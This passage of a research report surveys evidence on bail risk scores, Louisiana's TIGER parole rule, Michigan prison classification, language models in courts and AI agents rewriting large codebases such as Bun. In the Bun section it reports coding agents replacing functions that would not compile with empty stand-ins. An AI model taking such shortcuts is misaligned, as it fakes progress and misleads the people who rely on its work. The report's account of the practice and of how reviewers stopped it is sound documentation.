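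The economist Alex Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Moderate risk ended at 13 points and high risk began at 14. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug use (2) scored 13. If court staff could not verify that this person had a means of support, the score became 14. Defendants with 13 points were therefore very similar to those with 14. After the law took effect, judges released those with 13 points without money bail much more often, but did not change how they treated those with 14.

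Judges already knew defendants' risk categories before the law, so it changed only the advice they received. McKay reports a 50 percent increase in lenient decisions just below the cutoff, while the abstract of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gives 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. Both increases are large, given that judges remained free to decide as before.

Albright argues that the law changed who would take the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that judges did what lawmakers had asked. Neither explanation shows whether the extra releases were good decisions.

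### The randomized trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closest to measuring the quality of decisions directly. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the PSA. Imai and others published a first analysis in 2023, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) extended it with slightly updated data on 1,891 cases. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. A local formula turned the PSA scores into a recommendation of one or the other. The table is calculated from the case counts in the 2024 paper.

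| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond despite advice to set cash bail | 21% | 17% |
| Cash bail despite advice to use a signature bond | 9% | 7% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Cash bail if the judge had always followed the advice | 36% | 35% |

The first column shows how often the judge's decisions matched the advice when the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the advice raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge became slightly harsher in some cases and slightly more lenient in others.

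To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers looked at two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, which appears in the records. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. Randomization still makes it possible to compare how often the second error happens with and without the PSA. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same unknown number, K, would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge without the PSA gives signature bonds to 60 of those K people, K − 60 get cash bail needlessly. If the judge with the PSA gives them to 62, K − 62 do, which is two fewer whatever K is. The trial can therefore show whether the PSA reduced errors, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

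Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges risk scores did not significantly reduce missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They describe their data as interim, and the trial covers a single county.

They also asked how the court would have done by following the recommendation every time. No group in the trial did this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. For missed court dates and violent arrests, even the best result in that range was significantly worse than the judge's results with or without the PSA, mainly because the recommendation called for cash bail too often.

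The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why the algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic study but not in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the score ranked people. In Dane County, following the advice would also have raised the use of cash bail from about 25 to 36 percent of cases. Each person moved from a signature bond to cash bail adds an error unless that person would have committed misconduct, and most defendants do not. A score could therefore rank people better than the judge and still produce more errors if the local formula set the threshold for cash bail too low. The Dane County result partly reflects that formula, which local officials could change without changing the PSA.

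Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same test to a large language model and found that it also classified defendants less accurately than the judge. That comparison dates from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers could easily test current models the same way, since they would need only a model's recommendation for each of the old cases.

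### How often judges follow the advice

Judges in the same system can use a score very differently. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, looked at cases in which the tool recommended release. It found that 15 percent of judges followed that advice less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district explained some of the difference, but nothing the researchers could observe explained about half of it.

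The judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Yet the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reluctant judges could release more people without making the public less safe. That conclusion depends on both groups of judges having received similar defendants.

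*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined a much larger set of cases, 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment estimates only whether a person will return to court, because state law does not let judges consider danger to the public when setting bail. It recommended release on recognizance in 88 percent of cases. The next table shows how often judges followed its recommendations.

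| Charge | Advice to release on recognizance: judge did so | Advice against it: judge imposed supervision, bail or detention |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |

How often judges follow the assessment depends heavily on the charge. People charged with a violent felony had a 30 percent chance of release on recognizance when the assessment recommended release, only slightly higher than the 25 percent chance for people charged with a misdemeanor when it did not. Among violent felonies, judges followed recommendations to release in 48 percent of assault cases but only 11 percent of weapons cases.

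This emphasis looks mistaken under the legal standard, since people charged with violent felonies are somewhat more likely than others to return to court. Of those the assessment favored and judges released, 92 percent attended every court date. But as in the validation studies, that figure excludes everyone who stayed in jail.

The assessment recommended release for nearly the same share of each racial group, but judges followed that advice at different rates for each group. When it recommended release in violent felony cases, judges released 43 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 26 percent of Black people on recognizance, and set bail for 29, 39 and 44 percent respectively. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the cases, Black people were still 9 percentage points less likely than white people to be released on recognizance, down from 17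 points. The available data grouped charges into broad categories, so part of the remaining gap could reflect differences in the alleged offenses.

Judges in the Bronx followed 72 percent of recommendations to release people charged with nonviolent felonies, compared with about 40 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges also released more people against the assessment's advice in those cases, which suggests that they were generally more lenient rather than more attentive to the score.

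None of these figures shows that a judge read the recommendation. Goh and colleagues warn that judges may have agreed with it by coincidence. In the Dane County trial, when judges were not shown the recommendation, 70 percent of their decisions matched it anyway. Counting matches is therefore a poor way to measure a score's influence. Judges' own reports are no better a measure. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations.

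### Why judges overrule the score

The best reason for an override is that the judge knows something the formula does not include. In the mid-Atlantic city, the report judges received also mentioned matters such as homelessness and mental illness. To test whether this information helped, Angelova and colleagues modeled the habits of the better and weaker judges separately, using only the recorded factors to predict whom each group would release. The better judges outperformed the model of their own habits, so the additional information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, and would have made better decisions by following their usual pattern and ignoring everything else they learned about the person.

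Weaker judges were more reluctant than better judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score. Setting money bail requires guessing what the defendant can afford, and the report contained no information on that. The better judges more often ordered drug treatment, supervision or no contact with the victim. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

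Judges also react to events that have nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The judge usually hadn't been the one who released that person, so the case gave no information about the judge's own decisions. The drop came from the weaker judges, with no detectable reaction among the better ones.

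Fear of blame would explain that pattern. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant hurts someone, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and many described this imbalance. Judges in one county talked about not wanting a decision to put them in the next day's newspaper.

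A score can ease that fear or add to it. One judge admitted to citing the score when releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. But a judge who releases a person with a high score and is proved wrong has ignored an official warning. A theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, models this by treating the recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for rejecting it. In that model, advice changes decisions even when it contains no new information, as Albright found in Kentucky. A score designed to reduce detention could therefore increase it among people who score high.

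Esthappan found that judges used scores selectively, citing them when doing so helped protect them from blame and disregarding them otherwise. Judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. Interviews with 27 judges can't establish how common this is, but figures from New York City are consistent with it. When a person was charged with a violent felony, judges there almost always followed advice against release and usually rejected advice in favor of it.

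In many overrides, judges also count the same fact twice. New York's assessment already lowers a person's score for old warrants, convictions and unstable housing. Judges who saw a recommendation to release were still less likely to follow it when the person had any of these. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that judges penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. Unlike private information, these facts already have a weight in the formula, based on past outcomes. A judge who believes the weight is too low may be right, particularly where nobody has tested the formula locally, but would need evidence from many cases to know.

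### Do judges trust the scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available studies that judges rely too much on risk scores. Critics often worry that they will because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. Judges often override the scores everywhere researchers have looked. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence shrank over time, much as it did in Kentucky.

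Experiments with members of the public have had similar results. In one, people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but simply copying it would have made them more accurate still.

These averages could hide over-reliance on scores when judges are rushed. One judge Esthappan interviewed examined high scores critically when there was time, but went straight to the number when rushing into court without having read the file. Because bail hearings are so short, this may happen often. An override rate would not reveal it, since a rushed judge who follows the score and a careful one who agrees with it leave the same record. None of the studies here measured whether judges follow the score more closely on their busiest days, which would test this directly.

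### How modest is the effect?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They rely partly on a 2019 review of 22 before-and-after and similar studies by Viljoen and others. Its combined estimate is an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would reduce a court's jailing rate from 40 percent of defendants to about 30 percent. That change is not small, but the estimate should be discounted because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts often adopt a score alongside other reforms that also reduce jailing.

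The Dane County trial does not have that weakness, and it found no improvement. But the trial was small. With about 945 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs around 30 percent of the time, chance can produce a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, worsened outcomes by 2.4 points in total.

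Risk scores can predict well and still have a modest average effect. In Dane County, the advice changed about one decision in eighteen, on net, so even excellent advice could not have reduced errors by much. It is also unclear whether a more accurate model would help. In the mid-Atlantic city, a machine-learning version would have lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the simple score, far less than the 2.4 points lost through overrides.

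Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The judges in those studies were also free to reject the advice. Where officials must follow a system's output, they can't make either harmful or useful overrides, and a badly chosen threshold like the one in Dane County would apply to everybody.

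## Where does software now decide, or nearly decide, a person's liberty?

Judges can and often do overrule bail scores, but Louisiana's parole board cannot overrule the risk score it receives. Since August 2024, the state has denied parole, which is release from prison under supervision before a sentence ends, to anyone a computerized score rates as a moderate or high risk. When ProPublica and Verite News investigated the rule in 2025, seven national experts told them that no other state used risk scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically.

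### How Louisiana's score became a barrier

Before 2024, a three-member panel normally had to vote unanimously to grant parole. Two votes were enough if the prisoner had a low-risk score and met several other conditions, under the earlier provisions shown with their amendments in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024). A prisoner with a worse score could still get parole if all three members voted for it.

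The new law requires a unanimous vote in every case and makes the conditions compulsory. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five, and a prisoner must meet them all:

- no major disciplinary offense in the 36 months before becoming eligible (previously 12)
- 100 hours of pre-release programming, if the prison offers it
- treatment for substance abuse, where applicable
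- a literacy, adult education or job skills program, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a validated instrument that the corrections secretary has approved.

A prisoner can work toward the first four, but the fifth depends on a scoring system called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). According to ProPublica, most of its inputs come from the prisoner's past: the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. Nothing the prisoner has done in prison to reform affects the score, so a prisoner with a bad score cannot make up for it by completing every class.

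The corrections department built TIGER with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU). Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to use the scores to give the people with the highest risk the most counseling, therapy and job training. The 2024 law instead made a high score a reason to keep someone locked up.

LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. LSU does not explain how it measured accuracy. If accuracy means the share of predictions that turned out right, the old tool was only slightly better than a rule predicting that nobody would return to prison. That rule would have been right 53 to 58 percent of the time, since between 42 and 47 percent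 of Louisiana parolees returned within five years. TIGER would then be a real improvement, though still wrong about as many as one person in five.

### Calvin Alexander's hearing

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because the risk-assessment software TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record.

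Parole violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander told ProPublica that he had violated an earlier parole, connected to a 1994 conviction for drug possession, by drinking and staying out after curfew. He said officials told him that nothing he did would change his score. The board could once have weighed the old violation against his age, health and conduct in prison, but it never heard his case.

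Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether his rating might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica interviewed him nearly four years later, he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

Reporters chose these two men, so their cases can't show how often TIGER is wrong, but they do show that the board lost the power to parole someone despite a moderate or high score. Three former members told ProPublica they didn't object to the score as one factor among many, and one of them, the retired judge Tony Marabella, said he wouldn't have rejected a prisoner over a moderate rating. Some other members treated the advisory score as a rule even before the law did, refusing everyone rated moderate or high.

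On the five degrees of delegation, Louisiana's system acts alone when it refuses parole, since no official may review the case and overrule it. It has much less power to release anyone, because a low score only lets a prisoner go before a panel where a single vote can block release. People chose the instrument and the cutoff, but they did so for everyone at once. When ProPublica reported on the system, about 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, scored too high to qualify for parole, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible.

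### How many people has the score kept in prison?

The parole board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to a later ProPublica analysis. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about half to just over a quarter. At the old approval rate, the 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. Landry appointed five of the board's seven members, and the drop came from both fewer hearings and a stricter board.

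The score explains only part of the fall in hearings. The longer disciplinary requirement also excluded people, and the board's executive director, Francis Abbott, points out that a 2017 law had temporarily enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners, which then shrank. The most direct count comes from the new law's first four and a half months, when officials canceled at least 70 hearings because of a prisoner's score. That is about 16 a month, compared with the roughly 74 hearings a month the board had previously held. The count leaves out prisoners whose scores stopped officials from scheduling a hearing at all, so the full effect is probably larger.

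State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, defended it to a Senate committee by saying that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, so a growing backlog is an unlikely reason for the change. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said the reforms would improve public safety, and Abbott said they reflected the will of Louisiana's citizens.

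The safety argument deserves more attention than the efficiency argument. People in prison can't commit crimes outside it, and a consistent rule keeps the outcome from depending on which board members hear a case. But 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those released at the end of their sentences. Parole boards pick people who are less likely to reoffend, so these figures don't prove that parole itself reduces crime, but they do suggest that the old board was choosing reasonably well and that a strict score is replacing judgments that had some value.

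A companion law ended parole, with a few exceptions, for offenses committed on or after August 1, 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). The score therefore applies to people imprisoned for older crimes, and their number will shrink. The rule was still in force in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

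### The same score used to release people

TIGER has also helped people get out of prison. Andrew Hundley was sentenced to life without parole for a murder he committed at 15. After the Supreme Court made people in his position eligible for parole, Nordyke had a TIGER score calculated for his hearing. The score was low, and in 2016 Hundley became the first such prisoner in Louisiana to win parole. In 15 years of data, the developers had found that no one convicted of second-degree murder returned to prison after release, though a board relying on instinct might easily have considered these prisoners the most dangerous applicants.

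LSU also credits its work with helping to shrink the state's prison population by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021, saving more than $150 million a year. That gives the score too much credit, because the savings figure counts the whole fall in prisoners, and the 2017 law expanded parole over the same period. Still, the individual cases plausibly show that a low score gives an official a defensible reason to release someone with a frightening record, a benefit that critics of risk scores tend to overlook.

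UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) summarizes a study of New York's parole board by Hannah Laqueur and a colleague. They trained a machine-learning model to predict arrests within three years, and estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while eliminating racial disparities in release. As with the bail simulations, the result depends on estimating how people who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

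A government gets that benefit only if it acts on low scores. In Alabama, a low-risk rating has little effect on whether the board grants parole, according to an American Civil Liberties Union analysis reported in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026). Opposition at the hearing made a much bigger difference. Alabama's score only informs the board, while Louisiana's can block a release. The New York estimate would support making parole the default for people with low scores, but neither state has done so.

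### Michigan's prison security levels

Software also helps decide how much freedom people have inside prison. On December 1, 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections began testing a new system for assigning security levels at selected men's prisons. The department hired Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, to help develop it. The department's announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, describes a tool that predicts a prisoner's risk of future violence and draws on data that staff can review continuously, whereas the old system used information collected on a schedule.

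Michigan has about 32,000 prisoners and four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. A prisoner's level determines how freely he can move, how closely officers supervise him and which activities he can join. Prisoners at lower levels may have access to job training or higher education that prisoners at higher levels don't.

Classification can affect when a prisoner is released, even though a security level doesn't set the date. Hakim Crampton of the advocacy group Citizens for Prison Reform described a man who had passed his earliest release date but did not get parole because the prison still classified him as a gang member. When officials eventually reassessed him, they found that he had left the gang years earlier and removed the label. He then joined a program and went home, according to Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate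 violence* (2026). The case supports the department's argument for more frequent reviews, since up-to-date information might have freed him sooner.

#### What the 30 percent means

The department expects the tool to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, observed that the department did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at that figure. Daily Press instead reports a goal of cutting the risk of violence by 30 percent, which is a separate claim. A prison could predict assaults much better and still fail to prevent them, for instance if it had nowhere suitable to move the people it identified.

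Even if the number refers to accuracy, it could mean several things. Suppose the old system had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Raising the whole figure by 30 percent would give 0.78, which would be excellent for a tool of this kind, but raising only the part above 0.5 by 30 percent would give 0.63, a change few officers would notice. The department could also mean that the new system identifies 30 percent more violent prisoners, or that it raises 30 percent fewer false alarms.

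The higher figure is possible. *The Development and Validation of a Classification System*, a study of an automated Minnesota score that predicts severe and frequent misconduct in prison, reports average AUCs of about 0.83 for both women and men. That is well above the range for bail scores, probably because prisons watch the people they assess and have long records of their behavior. Minnesota has used a score of this type since June 2024, according to *Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct* (2025).

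Michigan will have trouble measuring the tool's benefit because, as with supervised defendants, closer supervision can prevent the outcome the tool predicts. Comparing assaults in the pilot prisons with those in similar prisons that kept the old system would be more informative than checking the predictions alone. The comparison group is important because violence is already rising. CBS News reported 355 assaults on Michigan prison staff in 2025, up from 299 in 2024, and 527 on prisoners, up from 481.

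#### Who makes the final decision

Michigan has not publicly said whether staff can override the new system, but its existing rules suggest that they can. Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification*, as in force in September 2024, defines a prisoner's classification as a determination based on the experience of correctional administrators. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* describes a standard product that also leaves the decision with staff. The product flags prisoners whose level may need to change, prepares the paperwork once a staff member approves, and records each override with the reasons for it, so managers can see where staff disagree with the scoring most often.

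If Michigan's version works the same way, it recommends a level or sets a default. Georgia is a clearer example of a default. An algorithm there weighs several factors and generates each prisoner's security level, which then goes to a warden or the warden's deputy for final approval under the policy of the state corrections department (GDC).

The Michigan tool may not be AI in any strong sense. The department mentions only "evidence-based and historical data", although Recidiviz describes its wider platform as using AI. The override policy probably matters more to a prisoner than whether the tool counts as AI. TIGER, which appears to use ordinary statistics, has more power over parole than any language model is known to have.

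### Language models in the courtroom

Judges and their staff began using language models without any law introducing them, mostly for research and drafting. In a survey UNESCO published in 2024, 44 percent of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court workers in 96 countries had used AI tools for their work. Only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or offered training. The survey included many people who aren't judges and predates today's models, so it is a poor guide to how many judges use them now.

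Two American cases from July 2025 show how AI can do more than assist a judge. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programs because it named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, a similar product. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

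Neither case put anyone in jail. The models were nominally at the lowest degree of delegation, helping with research or a first draft, but when the checks failed, their errors went into rulings that carried a judge's authority. Lawyers caught the errors because the opinions were public and the opposing side had a strong reason to read them closely. A two-minute bail hearing that produces a one-line order gives a defense lawyer far less to check.

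Researchers have also had a model make the decision itself. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Comparing decisions across the versions shows which of these two factors affected them.

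Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, although the law gave them no reason to consider it, and precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Posner and Saran could not get it to decide more like the judges by changing its instructions.

Someone who wants courts to treat like cases alike could take this as a strong argument for the model. It less strongly supports using one at a bail hearing, where a judge is supposed to consider the individual's circumstances and must predict behavior as well as apply rules. The language model in the Dane County comparison did worse than the judge at that kind of prediction, though it and GPT-4o are well behind today's best models.

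It is unclear whether any court has let a language model set bail. In the closest well-known case, in March 2023, Judge Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. He asked ChatGPT how courts approach bail when attackers have acted with cruelty, and quoted its answer in the order. He wrote that the quotation was meant only to give a broader picture of the law and was not an opinion on the merits. By his account, ChatGPT informed the decision without making it. The public knows about this only because he chose to disclose it, and a judge could privately ask a chatbot for a bail amount without leaving any trace in the record.

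## How much software do AI systems write, and who checks it?

Software teams normally record every change and who proposed it, so it is easier to measure what AI agents contribute to code than what chatbots contribute to court rulings. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on platform activity.

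### What the figures count

GitHub credits a pull request to an agent if it detects that an agent wrote the first draft. People may have rewritten that draft before merging it, or thrown it away. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that the 110 million figure does not measure lines of code, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect.

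The true share may be well above the minimum. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. That puts March at about 18 million out of 108 million, leaving 90 million with no detected agent. Since the 110 million were more than 40% of September's total, as many as 165 million pull requests that month had no detected agent. New users could explain some of that increase, but people are unlikely to have sped up so much in six months without help, so agents that GitHub failed to detect probably drafted some of these pull requests.

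An outside count gives a lower figure. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found an agent's mark on 32.5 percent of the pull requests it sampled from public GitHub projects through September 27. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, which outsiders can't see. Amplifying also notes that changes made in some AI-assisted editors carry no mark.

Surveys rely on developers' own estimates. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) cites a survey by the software company BairesDev in which the share of developers using AI to write at least half of their code rose from 12 to 42 percent in a year.

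OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, regularly works on a single task in the company's own software for more than six hours, often while staff are asleep. This is evidence about how long the tasks are and how long an agent runs unchecked, which a share of pull requests doesn't measure.

### Lines, pull requests and merged changes

A company that says AI writes most of its code could mean several things. The table shows an invented week in which a team's programmers open six small pull requests and its AI agent opens four large ones. The team merges all six from the programmers but only two from the agent.

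| | Programmers | Agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Lines of code in them | 600 | 1,400 | 70% |
| Pull requests merged | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Lines of code merged | 600 | 700 | 54% |

The team could truthfully say that AI wrote 70 percent of its code that week, or that AI accounted for a quarter of the changes the team accepted. If the programmers had also used AI autocomplete, AI's share of lines would be higher, but the agent's share of pull requests would still be 40 percent.

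GitHub's 40 percent matches the first row. It counts proposals, so it doesn't measure how many of the agents' drafts became part of a program. Agent-drafted pull requests change several files more often than others do (87 percent versus 79 percent), so agents may account for a larger share of lines than of pull requests.

None of these shares measures how useful the software is. Even Jay Parikh, an executive at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, told the company's developer conference that "completed work, not more code, is the output that matters".

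### Two large rewrites

Two projects from 2026 show how much of a large programming job one engineer can delegate to AI agents. Both were rewrites, which translate a working program into another programming language. Teams used to avoid rewrites because they took so long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a typical case, in which a team expects to need nine months but takes 18 or more because others keep adding features to the old version. Agents can finish before the old version has changed much. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord.

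The first project is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The second is the Copilot runtime, which manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agent. Jovanović (2026) examines it in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

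| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of the new version | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Method | All at once | Piece by piece |

#### Bun

Sumner wanted to eliminate a type of memory bug. A program has to release memory it no longer needs, and it can crash if it releases it too early or twice. In Zig, programmers write most of this clean-up by hand. Rust does much of it automatically, and its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that contains many of these mistakes.

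Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's language model, deciding how each common pattern in the old code should look in the new one. Claude wrote up the decisions as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second document. Sumner read over both documents.

Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. When he extended this to the whole program, agents sharing a folder began discarding one another's unfinished work within two minutes. He banned the commands that caused this and divided the job among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, though none of that code worked yet.

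The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which served as a to-do list. When a function wouldn't compile, some agents took the shortcut of replacing it with an empty stand-in. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the shortcuts stopped within hours.

The main check on correctness was Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, it makes almost 1.4 million checks. The agents worked through the failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new version on May 14.

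The reviewing agents had already caught other bugs. Each was given only the proposed change, without the writing agent's reasoning, and told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, code that compiled and looked plausible gave a block of memory to another component to release later, then released it immediately. The other component would have kept using that memory and then released it a second time.

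Nineteen known regressions, where something that used to work broke, still got through. One came from a line that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig always ran the instruction inside it, but Rust drops such lines from the version users receive, so the feature worked in developers' test builds and failed after release. Another arose because an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects had more than that.

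The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he was testing his employer's model. However, Anthropic put the new version into its own coding agent, Claude Code, in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code uses the new version by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy.

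The general release took much longer than the rewrite. Sumner had announced it for July 7, but Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists missed dates into mid-August.

#### The Copilot runtime

Stephen Toub led GitHub's rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), he says the project would have been unaffordable before AI agents. Agents wrote most of the code, and Toub's colleagues reviewed it and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs.

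InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code gradually, over 128 pull requests, using automated tests and human review. A connecting layer let old and new code work together, and the team kept releasing updates throughout. This is probably safer than Bun's method, because each new piece can run in real use before the next one arrives, and a new failure points to a recent change. Sumner rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary connecting code that somebody has to remove later.

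Although humans reviewed the code, Jovanović writes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained the whole program, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read the program once.

Neither project shows that agents can do the same for old systems in general. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a response to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of a million lines per engineer per month, calls it "dangerously naive" to think a few engineers with AI could modernize a multi-million-line system within months. The translation of Bun's half-million lines of Zig in 11 days makes that speed look less far-fetched. But Sumner had created the program he was translating and had an exceptionally thorough set of tests. A government department whose payment system has few tests,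 and whose original programmers have retired, would have neither advantage.

### More code, but little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events recorded between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, task records and calendar entries.

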